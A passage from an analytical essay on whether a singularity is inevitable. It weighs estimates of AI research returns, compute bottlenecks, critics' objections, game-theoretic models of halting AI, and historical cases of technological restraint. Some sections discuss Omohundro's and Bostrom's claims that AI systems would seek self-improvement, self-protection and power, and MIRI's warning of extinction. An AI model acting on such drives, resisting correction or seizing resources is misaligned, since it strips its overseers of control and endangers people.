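Suppose β is 1. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If *r* is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and there is no runaway. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for how long AI training efficiency has recently taken to double.

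| Total gain in efficiency | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 7.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Millionfold | 38 years | 7.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Billionfold | 159 years | 11 years | 2.9 years |

Even when *r* is 0.8, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency eventually passes any level. At 1.2, efficiency would become infinite just before the end of the third year, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If software can become only a thousand times more efficient, the runaway at 1.2 stops after ten doublings, when progress is four times as fast as at the start. If it can become a million times more efficient, progress reaches 16 times its original speed.

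Another reason the curve cannot become vertical is that each AI system takes time to build the next, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it stays at three months, only forty generations fit into ten years, and capability remains finite however large each step is. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time quickly shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can sometimes improve a model without retraining it, though it is unclear how far that can go.

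Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, as when d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*. A singularity in the sense used here does not require anything to become infinite. His results therefore limit how fast change could become, but they do not show that people could keep up with it.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* from historical data on three fields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for two of the three fields are compatible with no runaway.

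Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that the rate would less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing quickly over the same period, and some of the gains attributed to researchers came from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high. They also list reasons why it could be too low, such as the omission of improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

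In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant scientist. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Improving efficiency alone eventually leaves research limited by the tasks that only people can do, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers thinly over more tasks. A runaway needs the returns on both to exceed 1.

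Tadepalli puts the returns at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and at 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. A runaway occurs in 49 per cent of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. A runaway occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49 per cent figure does not account for every obstacle.

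In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. On their assumptions, this acceleration would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's leading Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

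They conclude that no runaway has begun, but the margin is sensitive to their assumption that efficiency triples each year, the same rate at which they think research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, as in the table, it would grow more than sixfold a year, and the same calculation would put the threshold at about 9 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put the threshold at about 7 per cent. But figures for the computing that developers have used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, and research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

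### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its products. Better software could multiply the number of machine researchers in months, but the factories needed for new chips take years to build. Millions of machine researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

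Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop of AI improving AI depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so a larger workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. In that model, researchers and computing power are strong complements, so more researchers achieve little without more chips. Their data on computing and wages were too limited to decide between the two models.

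Better software reduces the computing a given experiment needs, but it also lets developers train more powerful models on the same chips. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the biggest models, a fixed number of chips will still run the same number of useful experiments. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and that better predictions could reduce the need for large experiments. They also think machine researchers might turn to methods that need less computing, or find improvements by reasoning alone. Nobody has shown that these substitutes would be enough.

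There is also evidence that better algorithms have their full effect only when computing power grows. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals *T*, the computing power used in training, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic quality. If *T* stops growing, capability can never exceed *T* squared, however good the algorithms become. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have ever more chips, and they might have looked for other kinds if the supply had been fixed.

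In the long run, however, the supply of computing power can grow. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage would limit the loop to the speed at which people and machines can build chips and power stations. This is a serious objection to a runaway within months, but a much weaker one to a runaway over decades. Davidson and three co-authors have shown that if AI took over research on both software and hardware quickly enough, growth could in principle explode even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

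### Thorstad's and Walsh's objections

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, because intelligence would have to grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate, and that nobody has produced correspondingly strong evidence. He does not argue that it is physically impossible. He cites von Foerster's formula for world population as a warning about extrapolating accelerating growth. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper replied that standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can replace most workers and money can buy more AI. Another commenter answered that the burden of proof still lies with those who make the claim. The estimates of *r* are the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, but they are still too uncertain to meet his standard.

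In "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines may surpass people but gives six reasons to doubt that this would lead to runaway growth. Yampolskiy, who had raised similar points himself, tried to answer them in "The Singularity May Be Near" (2017).

Both critics say that improvements become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. But the growth model already includes this effect as β, and efficiency can still run away if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Walsh adds that a machine might improve itself infinitely often and still never pass some fixed level, as in the example that stopped at 21 per cent. Yampolskiy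 replies that shrinking gains can add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... He is right, but that sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so it gives little support to the idea of a fast explosion.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole becomes only ten times faster. A commenter on Harris's summary replies that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by using more computing to produce data or better algorithms to reduce the amount they need. This is plausible for some inputs, but Whitfill and Wu's two models give opposite results, so it cannot be assumed.

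Both critics point to physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yampolskiy replies that the limits to intelligence may be so distant that machine intelligence would seem to explode long before reaching them. The limits on chips are better known than those on software, and a runaway in software alone would need room for many doublings.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But this depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning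 by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that any measure of intelligence that explodes can be rescaled into one that does not. It is more useful to ask what the machines can do, especially how much faster they can do research.

Walsh's best-known example is a dog that, even if it thought much faster, would still not play chess. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog might learn to play, given thousands of years of training, but he admits that this is speculation. Walsh's example can be answered without it. If machines can already do the work of a good researcher, running them ten times as fast produces more research, at least wherever they do not have to wait for experiments.

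Walsh also doubts that human intelligence marks any special threshold. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on such a threshold, because it requires only machines that are good enough at AI research, and Chalmers allows that the process could begin below the human level. Walsh also points out that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no computer program can solve every case of them. This objection is weaker still, because machines could far surpass people without solving those problems.

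His remaining objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Yampolskiy thinks this is probably the strongest of the six objections, but replies that a superintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. He is assuming that the machine already exists, while the dispute is about whether less capable machines could reach that level by improving one another. Tests of how well AI does AI research are more direct evidence on that question than a definition is.

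### AI research by AI in 2026

AI now does much of the routine work of AI development. Chan and colleagues report that its share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company said the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent and more computing power, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

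The likely effect on speed is smaller than these shares suggest. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 99 per cent, it would go 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from the last tasks machines learn to do, which are likely to be the hardest.

Machines have been much better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, compare research to an orchard in which AI can reach apples only up to a certain height. In January 2026 an AI system improved code for predicting the shapes of proteins, making it more than 15 per cent better than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said that its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better". People made a deeper advance by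 inventing a new training method called Muon. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

AI also struggles to carry out whole research projects alone. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

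Kirgis and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on these tests, says that agents currently lack creativity and judgement, and that more targeted training might overcome this.

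These samples are small, and there are signs that judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' and researchers' choices of what to do at various points in research projects. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing well among possible next steps is still easier than thinking of a new direction. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not necessarily mean that progress will keep accelerating, since a larger improvement in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner.

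### Necessary, probable or conditional

Good was wrong to say "unquestionably". Software can drive a runaway only if machines can do nearly all the tasks in AI research, including the inventive ones, if *r* stays above 1, if the machines have enough computing for their experiments, and if many doublings are possible before progress reaches physical limits. Nobody has shown that any of these conditions must hold.

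A runaway is not clearly probable either. Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent does not account for the shortage of computing power for experiments. Ord said in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that an explosion from self-improvement was credible but probably would not happen. Chan and colleagues, who include senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. METR, an organisation that tests AI, published forecasts in August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts predate most of the progress described here, and they concern a much milder event than a runaway, over a short period.

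A longer wait strengthens this premise less than it strengthens others. An event with a constant yearly chance becomes almost certain over enough centuries, but if *r* for software stays below 1, the software loop is no more likely to run away after a thousand years than after one. More time can allow other loops to develop. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips, which are then used to produce better AI. Future researchers might also find a kind of AI that is easier to improve than today's.

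A singularity might not require a runaway. With *r* at 0.8, software would still become a thousand times more efficient in less than eight years, which could be too fast for people to follow. The change might also begin with a jump. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Superhuman AI therefore looks likely if research continues, and very fast change looks plausible even if the loop eventually slows down.

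All of this assumes that someone keeps building the next generation of AI. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people, or the machines themselves, might decide not to build it.

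## Whether competition makes stopping impossible

People who think AI research cannot stop usually cite one of two pressures. The first is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so any human or machine that could have more of it would have a reason to want it. The second is that a company or state that stops building better AI may fall behind a rival that continues. Either pressure would answer Chalmers's doubt about motivation, but the first would apply even to an agent alone in the world.

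### Whether almost any goal calls for more intelligence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. By drives he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom developed a similar idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Among these he included cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, by which he meant ever more efficient ways of using resources to achieve an agent's goals. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them if it were more intelligent and had better computers.

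Bostrom noted that an agent may not always seek more intelligence. Gaining intelligence takes time and resources, and an agent that can get reliable advice may need little of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expected an agent to value increasing its intelligence very highly in the special case where its goals are almost unlimited and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence.

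In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. To test Bostrom's thesis, he imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks whether an agent with *n* options has a greater than 1 in *n* chance of choosing the one that makes it more intelligent.

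Gallow found no such bias, and none towards better technology or more resources. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its mind first. He did find that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their existing desires, and allow more choices later. The bias towards preserving desires could even work against an intelligence explosion. A machine's more intelligent successor might want different things, so the machine would have a reason not to build one until it knew how to pass on its goals.

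However, developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Companies train AI to do difficult and valuable work, and goals of that kind probably benefit from greater intelligence more often than random ones do. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but he doubts that assumption.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the convergence claim that agents with different goals will tend to seek power in general. In his model, an agent ranks its options by the best prospects that each leaves open, so an option that leaves open everything another does, and more, is never the worse choice, whatever the agent's goal. But most options are not related in this way. Whether a fleet of ships or a library gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants, so we can't predict its choice just from knowing that power is useful. Tarsney concludes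 that convergence predicts little about most choices, but more when an agent has a good chance of almost absolute power, because that would serve nearly any goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes Gallow's distinction with a different example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He mainly argues against the much stronger claim that AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A singularity doesn't require that, since machines could improve their successors without harming anyone, but his point that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one useful means still applies. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step in Bostrom's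 argument, which depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and argues that the leading accounts do not support the dangerous kind of convergence.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states. States seek power but do not always try to destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. The pursuit of intelligence could be restrained in the same way, since people generally value being clever but few devote their lives to becoming cleverer.

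Even if every agent wanted greater intelligence, a society might not build it. Bostrom notes that the mechanised loom made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose it. Conversely, rivals sometimes build weapons that they would all prefer nobody had. Whether a society builds a technology depends less on whether it is useful in general than on who gains from it and what happens to those who refuse it.

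### How rivals force one another to adopt a technology

Vinge thought that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". In his view, each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to defeat safety rules, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would choose the more capable machine.

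Vinge's argument is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics have long replied that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Allan Dafoe, who directs work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, answered in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology when it appears, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe's mechanism works even if nobody wants the result. It still allows some choice on a small scale, since a village can refuse a machine as long as no rival uses it against them.

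Competition favours a technology only if it gives its adopters an advantage soon enough to matter. A superhuman machine that its makers could not control might give them no advantage.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, make a bold case for technological determinism. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose, and that people can delay this but not prevent it. One of their reasons is that different people make the same discoveries independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to make aluminium, and in the 1930s Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine. Their other reason is that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés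 reached Mexico in 1519, he found cities laid out on grids, irrigated farms, tax officials and a standing army.

These examples support a weaker conclusion. Hall and Héroult, like Newton and Leibniz, belonged to one connected scientific culture. Isolated societies converged on some inventions but not others. The Aztecs had separately developed farming and a state, but they fought Cortés with obsidian blades, and people in Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport.

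Barnett and colleagues also cite bans that failed. Britain prohibited the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to contain it, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. They argue that a ban can work when a technology has good substitutes, but will fail when the technology gives quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else provides.

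A writer for the Cosmos Institute replied to the essay section by section, calling its outlook "more akin to faith than law" and pointing out that people have steered technology before. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of the household refrigerator, which could have run on burning gas but uses an electric motor because the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought. This is good evidence against a fixed path, but not against Bostrom's completion conjecture, which concerns capabilities, since either design would have kept food cold. Similarly, a world that avoided today's kind of AI could still reach superhuman intelligence by another route.

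### When two rivals build and when they stop

The argument from competition can be stated more exactly as a simple game in which two states each choose to build greater-than-human AI or stop. Each state gives a score of 4 to building alone, 3 to both stopping, 1 to both building, and 0 to stopping while its rival builds. The table shows one state's average score, and the rival's scores mirror it.

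| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection: stop | 3 | 0 |
| No inspection: build | 4 | 1 |
| 80 per cent of secret building caught: stop | 3 | 0.8 |
| 80 per cent of secret building caught: build | 1.6 | 1 |

Without inspection, each state scores higher by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and score 1, although each would score 3 if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

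Suppose inspectors catch secret building with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to start building and catch up. A state that cheats scores 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 4 − 3*p*. Cheating is worse than stopping when *p* is above one-third. At 80 per cent, cheating averages 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

Inspection does not guarantee a halt, because building is still the better choice for a state that is sure its rival will build. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is better when

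*q* > (1 − *p*)/2*p*

With 80 per cent detection, each state needs to believe there is more than a 1 in 8 chance that the other will stop. With 50 per cent detection, it needs to believe the other is more likely than not to stop. With detection at one-third or below, even certainty that the other will stop is not enough.

The scores are invented, but other scores with the same order of preference would produce the same pattern at different thresholds. Adding rivals makes a halt harder. If ten states or companies could build the technology, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement for a decade, the chance that all ten kept it would be about 35 per cent.

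Detection could also become harder with time. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the computing needed for a given level of capability would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. Banning research on algorithms as well as large training runs would slow this decline, but inspectors would find the research much harder to monitor than data centres.

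### Cases of restraint

Human reproductive cloning is the closest example of a technology that people have stopped. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban cloning human babies, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of one. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent counterexample, but note that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. Both points are right. Parents and states had little to gain, the risk to the child was high, and most people found the idea repellent, so the bans faced little pressure.

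The ban on biological weapons came under more pressure. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty opened for signature in 1972 banned their development and possession but included no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from one of its plants in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The treaty ended open development without stopping the technology, as the game predicts when cheating is hard to detect. The United States had also given up little, because it already had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them.

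Nuclear power was delayed, mostly because it became unprofitable. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the 1990s and has fallen to about 9 per cent. Strict regulation and public fear raised the cost of reactors in many countries, while coal and gas remained cheap. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, China is building more reactors, and world nuclear output reached a record in 2024. Barnett and colleagues convincingly attribute the decline to the availability of substitutes. Yet France and Germany, neighbours and trading partners with access to the same technology, made opposite choices without either losing its international standing.

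Japan's restraint with guns lasted much longer. Portuguese traders introduced firearms in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon fighting with thousands of them. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars in the early seventeenth century, they placed gunmakers under official control, and the development of firearms almost stopped. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes a society turning away from a weapon it had mastered. Later historians, including David Howell, have found that villagers kept many guns, mainly to frighten animals away from crops, so the Japanese never gave them up completely. With no wars at home and little contact with foreigners, the shoguns had hardly any reason to improve their weapons. In 1853 an American fleet with steam-powered warships sailed into Tokyo Bay and demanded trade. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set about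 importing Western technology. The shoguns had delayed better guns for more than two centuries, until a rival arrived from outside, as Dafoe's account would predict.

None of these technologies offered the quick, overwhelming advantage that people expect from superhuman AI, so Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. States have clearly managed to go without a weapon that has no equal, often because an ally protected them or inspectors were watching. But other states built it, and nobody has managed to abolish it. The comparison favours the claim that a singularity is inevitable, because a single builder could start one, so a halt has to restrain everyone able to build.

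The oldest successful restraint among these cases lasted about 250 years, but the claim that the singularity is inevitable has no date attached, so it could still come true thousands of years from now. The cases show that rivals can delay a technology for generations, which refutes the view that restraint never works, but they do not show that a halt can last for ever.

### When people believe they cannot stop

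Some critics think that belief in the singularity's inevitability is itself much of what drives development towards it. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. Investors fund superhuman AI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. This leaves other kinds of AI short of money and people. Talk of an arms race with China also makes restraint look unpatriotic. O'Sullivan suspects that technology executives who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

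Fisher and Severini also describe the belief as self-fulfilling, but they are less suspicious of motives. They think admitting how uncertain the forecast is would leave governments and companies more room to act.

In the game, two states with good inspectors can both do well by stopping, but if each is certain that the other will build, both build. Expecting the other to stop would be just as self-fulfilling if both states did so. The critics are therefore right that confident talk of inevitability can cause a race. They go too far if they infer that there would be no race without it, because where nobody can detect cheating, each state gains by building, no matter what it expects the other to do.

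Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also reject inevitability, but they take the danger of superintelligence more seriously than O'Sullivan, who thinks companies exaggerate it to gain influence. In *The Problem* (2024), they warn that people could build superintelligence soon and that, with anything like current methods, the expected result is human extinction. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They note, for example, that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days. They still hold that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe.

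If MIRI is right about the danger, a state that builds superintelligence gains nothing, because its own people die too. Building alone would then deserve the lowest score in the table, and a state that understood this would stop whatever its rival did. Vinge's argument is therefore weakest in the case he chose to illustrate it, where every government is terrified, because governments that fear superintelligence itself, rather than losing the race to build it, have no reason to continue. But a single rival would be enough to keep the 
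danger alive if it did not believe the danger was real, or thought it could control a machine that others could not.

### The proposals of 2026 to slow AI down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some who were building the most advanced AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not say how much to slow development or for how long.

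Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Their support suggests that the main American competitors would rather slow down together than race, as in the game, but saying so required little of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause, so this too is a proposal for delay.

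Even a short compulsory wait would keep Ord's generation time from shrinking towards zero. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations of AI a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Superhuman minds could still arrive, but people might have time to understand each one before the next. If they managed to, the result would not be a singularity in the sense used here.

Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman came closer to proposing a lasting limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes their plan for companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If nobody produced adequate safeguards, the limit then in force would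 become permanent. But they call for limits that evolve, so they evidently expect to pass at least some of them.

Such an agreement also requires a way to measure AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. If he is right, a company could exceed the limit without appearing to, which has the same effect in the game as a low chance of detection. A law in one country would share this weakness and would also not bind developers elsewhere.

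### What a permanent halt would need

Competition would not prevent a halt if the world were governed by what Bostrom calls a "singleton", an agent or world order that faces no serious rival and can settle policy for the whole world. A singleton could ban greater-than-human AI without fear of losing a race. The halt would be permanent if the singleton's institutions and aims became so stable that nothing could later change them. Writers on the far future call this lock-in.

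Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent singleton would usually have reasons to perfect its technology, since better technology would help it shape the world as it wants. But he lists possible exceptions: its values might forbid some kinds of research, it might have bound itself by a promise, or it might worry about its own survival. A world government might suppress technologies that would make rebellion easier, and minds more intelligent than its own officials would be an obvious candidate.

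Such an order would have to control every place where people could build advanced computers, including any settlements in space. It would have to go thousands of years without appointing a leader who wanted to lift the ban. It would have to keep watching for secret research even after generations had passed without any, and do all this without the machines it had forbidden.

The chance of a permanent halt depends mainly on whether the risk of failure declines with time. If the ban has a 10 per cent chance of failing in every century, its chance of lasting 5,000 years is about 0.5 per cent, and its chance of lasting for ever is zero. If the risk begins at 10 per cent but halves each century, because the order enforcing the ban becomes more secure with age, the ban has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. No government in history provides much evidence that the risk would fall in this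 way, though none has had the surveillance that modern computers make possible.

AI itself might provide the missing stability. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by AI could hold to fixed goals for millions of years or longer. They could keep exact copies of their goals, correct errors in the copies, and appoint successors that shared the same goals. But AI able to run a world government could probably do AI research too, so the rulers would have to build machines almost good enough to start an intelligence explosion and then stop. If they used superhuman machines, the singularity might have happened before the halt began.

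Competition therefore makes a permanent halt hard to achieve, but not impossible. Rivals would first have to trust one another, or one of them would have to defeat all the rest. The halt would also have to survive any collapse of civilisation, which would destroy the inspectors and the government that backed them. Nobody would then be enforcing the ban, although the survivors would also have lost the factories they needed to break it.

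## Whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild industry

In a collapse of civilisation, people everywhere would lose the ability to make most industrial technology, though some of them would survive. This has never happened. The collapses historians usually write about affected one state or region while the rest of the world carried on. The evidence therefore comes from smaller disasters and from what would be left for survivors to use.

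### Regional falls and a worldwide collapse

Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the palace states of Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey fell, and Egypt and Assyria lost much of their power. The Greeks then lived without writing for several centuries. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century AD. The city of Rome had once held more than a million people, and its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, according to A Happier World, a video series based on *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill.

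These regions recovered with outside help. The Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenician one, and western Europeans recovered much of ancient mathematics and medicine from Arabic and Byzantine scholars. Hiroshima recovered much faster. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people there in 1945, but some trains were running within days and the population had returned to its earlier size within a decade. The rest of Japan could still send food, rails and engineers, whereas survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no neighbours able to help them.

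No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's people. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, but only about a tenth of humanity, and it did little lasting harm to Europe's technology. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, adds that Rome fell gradually and that the regions it had ruled kept many elements of civilisation, which makes it a poor model for a sudden global catastrophe.

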